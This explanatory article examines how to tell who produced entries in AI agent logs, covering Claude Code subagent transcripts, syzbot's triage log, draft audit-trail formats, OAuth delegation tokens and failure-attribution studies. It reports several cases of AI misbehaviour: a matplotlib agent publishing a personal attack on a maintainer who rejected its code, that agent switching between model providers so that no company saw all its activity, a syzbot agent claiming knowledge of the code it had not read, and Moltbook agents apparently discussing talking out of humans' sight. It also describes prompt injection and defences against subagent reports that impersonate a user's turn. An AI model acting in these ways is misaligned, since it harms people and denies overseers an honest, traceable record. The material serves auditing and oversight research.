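The `uuid` identifies this entry and the `parentUuid` the one before it, so a reader can follow the chain backwards from any point. The `tool_use_id` matches the result to the tool call that requested it. Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* explains that `isSidechain` is true on every line of a subagent's transcript and that `agentId` identifies the subagent. A model-generated entry also contains the model's name, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", and the name and input of any tool the model called. E3 has no model name because the number came from a database. Pearce checked these fields against a version of Claude Code from May 2026, and some details may have changed since.

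This entry has the role "user", although no person typed 1,240. The table shows the role each of the first five entries would have. The subagent has its own transcript, which shares some entries with the main one.

| Entry | Producer | Role in the main transcript | Role in the subagent's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: the question | Analyst | "user" | Absent |
| E2: the hand-off | Agent | "assistant" | "user" |
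| E3: 1,240 | Query tool | Absent | "user" |
| E4: "1,240 parts" | Subagent | "user" | "assistant" |
| E5: the draft | Agent | "assistant" | Absent |

All four producers appear as "user" somewhere. The subagent's transcript has two "user" entries, and neither came from a person.

### Why the role is not the producer

In Claude's interface, a message's role shows whether the text went into the model or came out of it. Everything that goes in during the conversation has the role "user", whoever or whatever wrote it. This is enough for the model to continue the conversation, but a reviewer who reads "user" as "the person" will blame people for things they never wrote.

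The harness adds text too. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, Claude Code replaces the earlier part with a summary written by a model. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, a set of notes on the files, reports that the shortened conversation opens with a user message that has a standard beginning. If the analyst had typed "count parts, not boxes" and the summary reduced this to "count the shipment", the "user" entry would be a model's paraphrase of the analyst's instruction that leaves out "parts, not boxes".

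A reader can often work out who or what produced an entry. Tool results have their own content type, summaries have a standard opening, and the first message in a subagent's transcript is normally the task that the parent agent wrote. But these are only rules of thumb. According to Anthropic, a person can open a running subagent's transcript and type a message to it, and other agents can send it messages. A reader who assumes that every later instruction came from the parent could credit the parent with a person's decision.

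The model receives the same roles, so it can misattribute text as well. Claude Code has several defences against this. Before the parent model receives a subagent's report, Claude Code scans it for lines that imitate the start of a person's or the assistant's turn, and inserts a backslash so that they read as ordinary text. A report returned as the subagent's result also has a header that labels any instructions or approvals in the report as the subagent's words, with no authority from the user.

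The header is only text for the model to consider, so it may not always work. Claude Code's permission system is a firmer barrier, because no message from another agent counts as the user's approval of an action that needs permission. But it doesn't stop false statements. If E4 had read "1,240 parts, confirmed by the analyst", the agent might have copied the confirmation into its draft. A reviewer could check this against everything the analyst typed, but would first have to remove the "user" entries that the analyst didn't type.

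### A published log that labels its entries by type

Other harnesses label entries by what produced them. Google's syzbot looks for bugs in the Linux kernel by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. An agent first decides whether a new patch is worth fuzzing, and syzbot publishes the agent's log. On 1 July 2026, the agent examined the patch that shortened the kernel's AI label to "Assisted-by: LLM". The log, syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), has five entries.

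| Entry | Type | Name | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | flow | patch-triage | The final answer |
| 1 | action | read-patch-diff | The text of the patch |
| 2 | agent | patch-evaluator | The model's name, its instructions, the prompt and the final answer |
| 3 | llm | patch-evaluator | Token counts and the model's "thoughts" |
| 4 | tool | set-results | The answer as the model submitted it |

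The type column is much more useful than a role. Ordinary code produced entry 1, and a model generated the text in entry 3. The log also includes the full instructions, so a reviewer can check what the agent had to do.

The order of the entries could still mislead a reader. Entry 0 contains the final answer, although the agent reached it last, because the log lists each process at the point where it starts and puts the result in the same entry. The timestamps don't show the order either, since all five give the same minute. The sentence that explains the answer appears four times, in entries 0, 2 and 4 (twice), but the model generated it only once.

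The log also lets a reader compare the agent's stated reasons with its actions. The instructions told the agent to examine the source code with its tools and not to rely on its internal knowledge of the kernel. Its only tool call submitted its answer, so it opened no source files. This did no harm, because the patch only edited documentation and the instructions excluded such patches. But in the "thoughts" in entry 3, the agent cites "my understanding of the codebase", which in this run cannot have come from reading the code.

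Those "thoughts" are probably not the model's actual reasoning either. They run to more than 110 English words, which would take more than 60 tokens, but the log records only 60 tokens of thinking. The model's provider most likely returned a rewritten version. It is therefore uncertain who or what wrote this text, even though the entry has a type, a model name and a time.

The log also omits the patch's human author. The harness applied the patch to its own copy of the kernel and committed it under the name "syz-cluster", and the agent's prompt repeated that name in the author line. Someone reading only this log would conclude that a program had written the patch.

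### What reaches the parent

Pearce uses an invented run to show the gap between a subagent's work and its parent's record of it. A subagent called "pm" has to read an issue (a task or problem listed on GitHub) and draft acceptance criteria for it. Its transcript has 16 lines. The parent's transcript has one entry for the whole run, with the subagent's final message and totals of 132 seconds, about 180,000 tokens and seven tool calls. Four of the calls read files, one looked up the issue and two posted comments.

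The totals don't include which files the subagent read or what its comments said. Its final message ends by mentioning one comment ("See comment on the issue"), although it called the comment tool twice. The second call might have repeated a failed first one, or the subagent might have posted two comments and mentioned only one. A reader would need the subagent's own transcript to find out which happened.

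Subagents can write most of a session's transcript data. The developer lvwerra measured three real sessions, and in one of them 22 subagents wrote 200 MB of transcripts while the parent wrote 101 MB. In the other two, the subagents wrote less than their parents, but someone reading only the main transcripts would still have missed the work of 38 subagents in one session and 10 in the other.

The link between a parent's transcript and its subagent's is fragile. In Pearce's account, the parent's entry contains the subagent's identifier, which is also in the name of the subagent's file. The lines of the subagent's transcript don't identify the parent. They have their own session identifier, and the parent's appears only in the folder's name. A small companion file records which of the parent's tool calls started the subagent. lvwerra searched a parent transcript for a subagent's identifier,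 found nothing, and located the link only in the companion file. The two may have looked at different versions, or at sessions in different states, but they agree that the companion file matters.

A company that copied the transcripts into one archive folder without their companion files could therefore lose the connection between a subagent's transcript and its parent's. A reviewer of the shipment report needs the subagent's file to find the database result. If the agent had started one subagent for each of twelve warehouses, the reviewer would have to match their files to the parent's transcript by time and wording. An exact text match may fail, because the harness's scan can add a backslash or a warning line to the parent's copy of a report.

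Nested subagents make this harder. Pearce found that Claude Code didn't allow subagents to start others, but Anthropic now allows three layers below the main conversation by default. In one of lvwerra's sessions, seven of the ten subagents were in the second layer. A figure from the third layer is summarized three times before it reaches the main agent, and each summary could omit its unit.

Claude Code takes snapshots of files so that a user can undo edits. According to Pearce, it logs these snapshots in the parent's transcript even when a subagent made the edit. To find out which agent changed a file, a reader has to compare the snapshots' times with those in the subagents' transcripts.

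The files may also be gone, because Claude Code deletes most transcripts, including those of subagents, after 30 days by default. If the analyst had prepared the report in early June, the evidence for E3 and E4 could have disappeared before anyone noticed the mistake in July. Users can choose a longer period, but a short one is safer. Anthropic warns that the files are unencrypted and contain anything that passes through a tool, including any password a command prints. A drug laboratory couldn't accept the default, because it must keep an audit trail for as long as the record the trail describes.

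### Why the model's name can mislead

The best evidence in a transcript of which model generated an entry is the model name recorded in that entry. Reviewers are more likely to look at the subagent's definition, a short file with its name, instructions and settings, which can give the wrong answer. The file may identify the model only by an *alias* such as "opus", which stands for whichever version Anthropic currently assigns to it. But if the main conversation runs on an Opus model, the subagent uses that same version, so two people could start the same subagent on the same day and get different models.

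The model named in a subagent's definition may not be the one that runs it. Claude Code uses the first of these that it finds: the model that the parent agent requests when it starts the subagent, the one in the definition, the one in a system setting, and the one that runs the parent conversation. Claude Code also ignores misspelled fields in the definition without reporting an error, so misspelling "model" can cause the subagent to run on a different model from the one the definition's author intended.

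Sometimes the harness uses a different model from the one requested. If a company's list of permitted models excludes the requested model, Claude Code chooses another, and it warns the user when this affects a top-level subagent in an interactive session. A user can also list fallback models in case the first is unavailable. If the harness switches models during a run, it adds a line at the start of the subagent's report. The early and later entries in the transcript then come from different models, so a single model name for the whole session would be wrong for some of them.

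The model a subagent runs on can depend on the type of account. Claude Code has a built-in subagent, Explore, that searches code. When the main conversation uses Anthropic's Fable model, Explore runs on Opus for people with a Claude subscription but on Fable for people who connect through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. Two colleagues with identical project files could therefore have different models search the same code.

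Those substitutions happen in the harness, where a user can find the rules. A substitution on the provider's servers would be harder to detect, because the transcript gets the model's name from the provider's reply. The user has to trust that the named model is the one that ran.

The model can also stay the same while the rest of the configuration changes. When somebody edits a subagent's definition, Claude Code detects this within seconds and uses the new instructions the next time an agent starts that subagent. The transcript may therefore list two runs of "pm" in one afternoon that followed different instructions. Also, if two files in the same folder define a subagent with the same name, Claude Code loads only one, depending on the order in which the computer happens to read them.

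The transcript is a better first place to look for a particular run's instructions than the definition, which may have changed since. Anthropic says transcripts can contain the system prompt (the standing instructions for a model), the tool definitions, the request settings and the instruction files that Claude Code loaded. When they do, the shipment company could check whether the subagent ever received the sentence about boxes of ten.

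### Proposals for a common format

An organisation that uses several agents has to handle several private formats, which the agents' developers can change at any time. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, offers a more general approach. It records each operation, such as a model call, as a *span* with its own identifier, its parent's identifier and its start and end times. Its conventions for generative AI have separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that responded. A log in this form can show that one model was substituted for another, if the provider reports it honestly.

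Two proposals concern agents specifically. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for whole conversations, and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log of an agent's actions. Both are Internet-Drafts, documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

Neither is a standard. Both are Internet-Drafts, which have no official standing and are valid for at most six months, and the IETF asks people to cite them only as work in progress. The latest version of Sharif's draft, from 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF's page for the first version of that draft lists it as an individual submission without a sponsoring stream, meaning that no part of the organisation had taken it up. The latest version of the Birkholz draft dates from 31 August. Its supporters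 have presented it at IETF meetings, and another draft, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), suggests it as a possible format for recording interactions.

| Information | Birkholz and colleagues | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time of each entry | Optional | Required |
| Types of entry | Message, tool call, tool result, reasoning, system event | Tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error, start or stop |
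| Producer | "user" or "assistant" for messages | The agent's identifier and software version |
| Model | Required once per session, optional for each message | Optional |
| Link to an earlier entry | Optional | Required |
| Content | The text itself | Hashes only |
| Software that wrote the record | Optional | Required if it isn't the agent |
| Person who intervened | No field | Optional, preferably a pseudonym or role |

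The Birkholz draft would leave the "user" role ambiguous. It defines "user" as input from a human or an "upstream agent", so E1 and E2 would both be labelled "user". The draft has a contributor field with the same four values as Agent Trace's, and it cites this field as its way of meeting rules that require logs to identify who acted. But the field applies to ranges of lines in files, not to messages. A harness could add its own field for messages, because the format allows extra fields, but other programs might not recognise it.

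Sharif's format identifies the agent in every entry but has no field for the person who instructed it. In the draft's example, an agent called "payment-bot" sends £500. Six records show that it checked the payment against a sanctions list, approved it with a confidence of 0.97 and carried it out. The first record lists the trigger as "api_request", meaning that a program started the session. None of the records identifies the person or company that wanted to send the money. The recipient is missing too, because the log contains only a hash of the payment's details. The model's name appears only in the record of the approval.

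Sharif replaces content with hashes to protect privacy, and requires anyone who needs the original text to store it elsewhere and link it to the log. In the shipment example, a reviewer with only the log could not see that the tool had returned a number without a unit. Hashing also hides short answers poorly, because someone who guessed that the tool had returned a whole number below a million could hash every candidate in seconds and find the match.

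Sharif's draft addresses lost subagent links more clearly. It requires each agent working in parallel to have its own session, and the parent's record of the delegation to refer to the new session. A reviewer would then not have to depend on folder names. However, the draft's list of fields for a delegation doesn't include that reference, so two programs might store it under different names.

Sharif also recommends that the first record of a session contain a hash of the agent's configuration, with a new entry whenever the configuration changes. Comparing hashes would show whether the agent had the same configuration in May and June. To see what had changed, a reviewer would also need the old prompt, so the company would have to keep a copy.

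### Hash chains

Sharif's log uses a *hash chain* to reveal later changes. Each record contains a hash of the one before it:

```text
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

JCS is a standard way of writing out a record so that the same fields always produce the same text. SHA-256 turns that text into a 256-bit number, which is written in hex as 64 characters. The first record has no predecessor, so its `prev_hash` is empty.

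Suppose E3, E4 and E5 are consecutive records in such a chain, and somebody alters E3 after the mistake comes to light. The hash of E3 no longer matches the one stored in E4. If they correct the hash in E4, that changes E4, so it no longer matches the hash stored in E5. To hide the alteration, they have to recalculate the hash stored in every later record.

Someone who controls the whole log can easily rebuild the chain. Sharif estimates that it takes about 0.1 milliseconds to write out a record in standard form and 0.01 milliseconds to hash it, so rebuilding a day's log of 10,000 records would take about a second. The new chain would pass every check, so the chain offers protection only if someone else holds one of its hashes. Sharif suggests storing each session's final hash in a separate system that does not allow changes, or obtaining a timestamp from an outside authority.

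Removing records from the end of a chain is even easier, since the remaining ones still match. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record, so a missing one should alert a reviewer. But an agent that crashes also leaves no closing record, so somebody who removed the last few records could blame a crash.

Privacy law also lets people ask a company to erase their personal data. Sharif replaces the erased record with a *tombstone*, which gives the reason for the deletion and keeps the original's hash so that the next record still matches. The next record's hash covers the erased text and not the tombstone, so the chain would not reveal a later change to that reason.

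### What a signature shows

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a code, called the signature, from the text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the text and the key. In Sharif's format, software writes out the record without its signature field, hashes the result, signs the hash and adds the signature. The next record's hash then covers the signature too. In Birkholz and colleagues' design, software signs the whole conversation at once, after it ends or at set checkpoints.

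Signatures make the one-second rebuild much harder, because anyone who alters a record now also needs the private key. But a signature only shows that the text hasn't changed since someone signed it with that key. E4, for example, could have a valid signature and still count boxes as parts. Birkholz and colleagues state that a valid signature does not guarantee that the contents are true, and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a set of IETF slides about the format, makes the same point.

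A signature also doesn't show that the named producer wrote the text. If a harness logged the agent's instructions to a subagent as a message from the analyst and then signed the file, the signature would be valid but the attribution would be wrong. If three agents shared one key, a signature would not show which of them had signed, just as the shared "AI_SERVICE" account did not show which of a laboratory's agents had used it. An attacker who stole the key could forge records that looked genuine, and a company that wanted to disown a genuine record could claim that someone had stolen its key. Birkholz and colleagues therefore recommend independent timestamps as well.

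Both drafts acknowledge that an agent that controls its own log can leave out or falsify entries. Sharif allows agents without a verified identity to control their own logs, but otherwise recommends that a separate program write the log, such as a gateway that all of the agent's requests pass through. The separate program should sign with its own key.

Sharif argues that such a recorder has "no incentive to omit or alter records". This is too optimistic, because the company that runs the agent will often run the gateway too, and may have reason to remove an embarrassing entry. An appendix to the draft describes a better arrangement, in which a compliance team or outside auditor controls a second copy that nobody can edit. Even then, a gateway can record only what passes through it. If the subagent had read the shipment figure from a file on the analyst's computer, the gateway might have no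 entry for E3. Because the figure came from a database, the reviewer may also be able to check the database's own log of the query.

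## Agents that act through a person's account

Neither the agent nor its harness could have rewritten the warehouse database's log of the query behind E3. But a database log usually lists only the account that ran a query, the time and the query itself. If the subagent had connected with the analyst's password, the log would name the analyst, even though the subagent ran the query.

### Credentials and producers

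A *credential* is whatever a system accepts as proof that a request comes from a particular account. It may be a password or an *API key*, which is a long secret string that programs use in place of a password. When a request reaches a mail server, database, cloud service or code host, the system checks the credential, finds the matching account and writes that account's name in its log. The system has no information about what happened before the request arrived, so a query would leave the same entry whether the subagent generated it or the analyst typed it, except perhaps for the network address.

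An agent that uses a person's login appears in outside logs as that person, as the agents did in the early history of the computer-checked proof. The alternative is often a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If several agents share one, like the laboratory's "AI_SERVICE", the log doesn't identify a particular person or agent.

Letting an agent use a person's login is tempting because it works immediately and the agent can do everything that person can. Setting up a separate login for the agent takes time. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of IT and security staff in which 23% estimated that setting up and maintaining an agent's login takes one to three days, and another 20% estimated four to ten days.

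### What the 68% figure measures

In *Your AI Agents Are Changing State. There's No Audit Trail*, Zhu (2026) wrote that 68% of organisations cannot tell afterwards whether a human or an AI agent took an action. This much-repeated figure comes from the same survey, whose sample Zhu put at more than 900 people. Zhu co-founded TierZero AI, which sells agents that keep an audit trail.

Baron's survey had 228 responses. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, ran it online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities and access, paid for it and helped write the questions.

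The survey asked how clearly respondents' organisations could distinguish agents' actions from people's. Only 32% answered "very clearly". The other 68% includes both people who can usually tell and people who can't tell at all. The summary of Baron's report and the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), both shortened this to "cannot clearly distinguish". Zhu then dropped "clearly" as well.

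In the same survey, however, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever initiated them, though only 25% agreed strongly. The survey also found that 18% used no agents. If all of those were among the 68%, the share among organisations that do use agents would be about 61%. All these figures are respondents' opinions of their own systems, which nobody tested.

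The answers about logins are more useful, because a security professional is likely to know them. Respondents could choose more than one.

| How the agent appears when it acts | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

In nearly a third of these organisations, some log entries under a person's name record an agent's actions. The sample is small and the sponsor had an interest in the result, but the practice is clearly not rare. Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible for an agent's unwanted action. The most common answer was security or IT teams, at 28%, while only 6% named the person who had set the agent to work and 15% were unsure.

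### Delegation and impersonation

A better log needs a credential that identifies more than one party. The usual starting point is OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. If you agree, an *authorization server* gives the app a *token*, a temporary pass that the app presents instead of your password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends this so that a program can swap one token for another when it has to call a further service on a user's behalf. It distinguishes two ways of doing so.

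In *impersonation*, the program receives the user's rights within a limited context and is "indistinguishable" from the user there. The authorization server may record the swap, but the standard doesn't require anyone else to know about it. In *delegation*, the program keeps its own identity, and the receiving system can identify the program as acting for the user.

Whether an agent gets delegation or impersonation can depend on one optional field. A program that asks for a new token must send a "subject token", which represents the user. It may also send an "actor token", which represents whoever will do the work. Delegation is impossible without the actor token, so a developer who leaves it out gets impersonation, and everything will appear to work. Even when the program sends both, the authorization server decides whether the new token identifies both parties.

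### A token for the analyst, the agent and the subagent

Suppose the shipment company uses delegation. The analyst's agent exchanges the analyst's token for one that names the agent, and the subagent exchanges that for its own. The subagent then sends the database a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "urn:example:company-login",
  "aud": "urn:example:warehouse-database",
  "exp": 1780392000,
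  "sub": "analyst@example.com",
  "scope": "shipments:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "urn:example:subagent-9f31",
    "act": {
      "sub": "urn:example:report-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three fields give the authorization server that issued the token, the system it is meant for, and the time it expires, which is 09:20 UTC on 2 June, about six minutes after the query. The outer "sub" (subject) is the person whose rights the token carries, and "scope" limits those rights to reading shipment data. The outer "act" (actor) identifies the subagent as the current actor, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before it. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor innermost.

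| How the subagent connects | What the database can log with the query |
|---|---|
| The analyst's password, or an impersonation token | The analyst |
| A shared service account | The service account |
| The delegation token above | The analyst, the subagent, the agent and the server that issued the token |

The database can log all this, but the standard doesn't require it to. A database that logs only the outer "sub" will list the analyst and nobody else, as it would under impersonation.

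The standard also requires the database to consider only the token's outer fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the query. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the subagent has permission, the database therefore can't refuse the query just because it came through the report agent. This keeps access rules simple, but it records the report agent, which wrote the subagent's task, in the part of the token that a receiving system has least reason to check or keep. That part may be the most useful to a reviewer of E3, because it leads to the transcript that contains E2.

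The token doesn't show that the subagent is an AI model. In the standard's first example, the actor is "admin@example.com", which could be a person or a script. The token also omits the model version, the prompt and the analyst's request. Most importantly, the subject is the person whose rights the subagent used, but the token doesn't show that this person wanted the query. If the agent had read a document containing hidden instructions to copy the customer list (*prompt injection*), the log would still list the analyst as the subject.

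### What the standards still lack

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 try to fill in the missing parts. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify actors by type. A type field would let the database log "subagent-9f31" as an AI agent. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the token exchange standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a chain through several exchanges. One authorization server might keep the report agent in the nested layer while another dropped it, and both would comply with the standard. Their draft defines six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the chain.

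*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a broader review of about 80 sources, found five gaps. Current systems cannot verify an agent's intent, trace responsibility through repeated delegation, or make sure a credential belongs to one uncompromised agent. Organisations cannot see much of what their agents do, and strong checks on every action may cost too much at scale.

The delegation gap matters most for attribution. OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove at the third or fourth step which person authorised which agent to do what. Attribution gets harder when agents in different companies delegate to each other, because no standard makes the companies' logs consistent enough to compare.

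Their review also separates four things that people call an agent's identity: the model, the configured agent, the *workload* (one running copy) and the delegated authority. The token above covers the authority and names the agents. Workload identity systems can back up such a name by checking properties of the running program, such as which software image it started from, before issuing it a short-lived certificate. That would make "subagent-9f31" more than a self-chosen label, but the certificate wouldn't show which prompt the subagent was following.

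Engineering can do more for attribution inside one company than Otsuka and colleagues suggest. They conclude that engineering alone won't close these gaps and that the field needs foundational research. However, the shipment company runs its own authorization server and database, so it could issue and log the token above using an existing standard. It would still be vulnerable to prompt injection, but its reviewers would know which agent's transcript to open. Foundational research is more relevant to agents that cross company boundaries and to hijacked agents.

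### NIST and the standards bodies in 2026

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative aims for standards that let agents from different makers work together. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper published the same month by NIST's cybersecurity centre, proposes to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents inside companies.

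The proposal includes most of what a reviewer of E3 would want. Access systems would distinguish agents from people, each agent would be linked to a specific user, logs would tie each action to the agent that took it, and the system would track where prompts and data came from. But much of the paper by Booth and colleagues consists of questions, including which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether that identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to bind an agent's action to a human's authorisation.

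The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a NIST talk on 10 November. The demonstration was still only planned at that point. In the meantime, NIST argued in a blog post drawing on the comments that many of the difficulties are "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". That description fits shared accounts better than it fits changing prompts.

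Work elsewhere is also at an early stage. In August the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that in November the IETF held an exploratory session in San Francisco on delegation and traceability for agents.

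### What large platforms record

Some large platforms can already log more than one party, depending on how the agent connects. By early 2026, when GitHub's own coding agent made a commit, GitHub listed Copilot as the author and the person who had assigned the task as co-author, which recorded both the producer and the instructing person. But if a developer ran another company's agent on a laptop, using the Git credentials stored there, GitHub would receive a commit under the developer's name, with at most a trailer showing that an agent had helped.

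Cloud providers built similar features before agents were common. If a person or program borrows a service account on Google Cloud, the audit log can include the chain of identities behind the request. Amazon's cloud has a field called "source identity", which administrators can require and which stays attached when a program moves from one role to another. An agent could use either feature, but both identify accounts, so they don't show whether the person at the start of the chain typed the request or left an agent running overnight.

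Microsoft offers agents their own identities in a company's directory, so administrators can list them separately from staff. This helps with agents the company knows about. Otsuka and colleagues argue that strict rules can make other agents harder to track, because employees whose agents the company blocks may run them through unofficial channels, outside its logs.

### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

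On Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, only AI agents could post and people could only watch. Within days, screenshots spread of agents apparently discussing how to talk where humans couldn't read them. Some readers took these as signs that machines were organising themselves. Others suspected that people had written the most striking posts, which is the reverse of the usual problem, where an agent's writing appears under a person's name.

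The site's records could not settle the argument. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that its database was open to outsiders and contained about 1.5 million agents' API keys but only about 17,000 human owners. The site didn't check whether a post came from a model, so anyone with a key could send one using an ordinary web request. Wiz could also read the keys themselves, so an outsider could have posted as someone else's agent. Any of four events could lie behind a post:

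| What happened | Producer | Credential on the post |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose its own subject and wrote the post | Agent | The agent's key |
| The owner told the agent what to write | Agent | The agent's key |
| The owner wrote the post and sent it | Owner | The agent's key |
| A stranger wrote it with a leaked key | Stranger | The agent's key |

The missing field is the producer. Moltbook could not have filled it by asking, because everyone posting there already claimed to be an agent, and a self-declared label would have been as unreliable as the kernel's. The field would need a source other than the poster, such as a signed receipt from the company running the model, with a hash of the text the model generated. A receipt would distinguish the agent's posts from those that people wrote by hand, but the reader would also need the prompt to distinguish the first two rows, because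 a model can repeat dictated words.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

There was much less doubt about the producer in a dispute that began on GitHub in February 2026. An account called "crabby-rathbun", presenting itself as an AI agent, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for new contributors. A long post then appeared on the agent's blog that accused Shambaugh by name of gatekeeping and prejudice and speculated that the maintainer was insecure.

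GitHub's record accurately showed which account made the proposal, what it contained and when Shambaugh closed it. But nobody outside could tell who ran the account, so Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a correction and appealed publicly for the operator to come forward. Someone eventually did so anonymously. They described the agent as a social experiment, denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, and said the agent had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did.

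The record here doesn't identify the person who instructed the agent. GitHub's terms allow automated accounts if a human sets them up and accepts responsibility for what they do, so on paper someone was accountable. But other users cannot see who that is, and GitHub itself may hold only an email address. A delegation token would not have helped, because the agent acted under its own account and used no one else's rights. Jones and colleagues note that neither delegation nor impersonation applies when a party acts on its own behalf. NIST's planned project wouldn't cover the case either, since its first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

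Knowing the operator's name would have given Shambaugh someone to hold responsible, but it would not have proved whether that person ordered the attack. Shambaugh thought it more likely that the agent had produced the post without being told to. The operator later shared the agent's standing instructions, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Those instructions may explain the post better than any single command, but they are weak evidence because an anonymous operator chose which files to release. Only a complete transcript, kept by someone else, could have settled whether the operator ordered the post.

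Publishing the name of the person behind every agent would expose people who use pseudonyms for good reasons, as many open-source contributors do. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents would reveal about the people they act for. The token exchange standard allows a token to represent a pseudonymous user. A code host could similarly verify an operator privately, show other users only a stable identifier, and disclose the name when a court or a serious complaint required it.

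## Experiments in working out authorship afterwards

With a complete transcript, a reviewer could have looked up whether the matplotlib agent's operator ordered the attack. Other questions are difficult even with a complete record. In the shipment example, all eight entries have a named producer, but a reviewer still has to work out that the error arose between E3 and E4. If the record lacks names, the reviewer also has to infer the producers. Researchers have tested how well software and people can locate errors and identify producers.

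### Finding the step that made a team of agents fail

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a test built from the logs of 184 failed tasks. The logs come from 127 teams of agents that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the teams, which produced one log each, with at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a team that researchers designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

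The test asks for the *decisive error*, which Zhang and colleagues define roughly as follows:

```text
decisive(i, t) = 1  if the task failed, but would have succeeded
                    had agent i acted correctly at step t
               = 0  otherwise

answer = the decisive pair (i, t) with the smallest t
```

Three specialists labelled the logs, each spending between 23 and 31 hours. They judged what a correction would have changed without rerunning the tasks. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed those until they agreed.

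Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, mainly GPT-4o, look for the same agent and step. In one method, the model received the whole log at once. In another, it received one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In the third, a binary search, it picked which half of the log contained the mistake and repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The table averages the results over both types of team, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the task.

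| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's best accuracies, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent was worse than guessing at naming the step. The best step accuracy was less than three percentage points above chance, and on the longest logs it was close to zero for all three methods.

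### Why named speakers do not settle it

A mistake can pass through many entries with different names on them. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake. The log correctly names the producer of each entry, but identifying which agent introduced the wrong city requires comparing the entries with the program's output.

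Naming the agent is easy once somebody has found the right step. The methods of Guo and colleagues and of *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) pick a step and copy the agent's name from the log.

Finding the step that caused a failure often takes information that the log lacks. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) estimate that in at least 21% of those cases developers cannot reliably attribute the failure from the agents' output alone. They collected 220 new failures and also kept the agents' inputs, prompts and tools. An agent that searched these full records found the right step in 30% of cases and named the right agent in 66%. Without the inputs and settings, those figures fell to 17% and 54%. In the shipment example, the missing information would include the exact wording of E2 and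 the subagent's instructions.

Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it failed to. Under the first rule, an annotator would blame E4, or E3 if they count a missing unit as a mistake. Under the second, they would blame E8 if the manager's job included checking figures against the database. All of these readings fit the same eight entries, so a better model could not choose between them, and the company has to decide which rule it wants.

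Even people who follow the same rule often disagree about which step was critical. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that three annotators agreed about 91% of the time in one set of runs, but only 67% of the time in a set of software-engineering runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes keeping each annotator's choice and reasons instead of forcing a single answer.

Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. They replayed each run to find the first action after which the task could no longer succeed. Of 596 failures, 66 (11%) had such an action. In most of the others, the agent stopped before it had finished.

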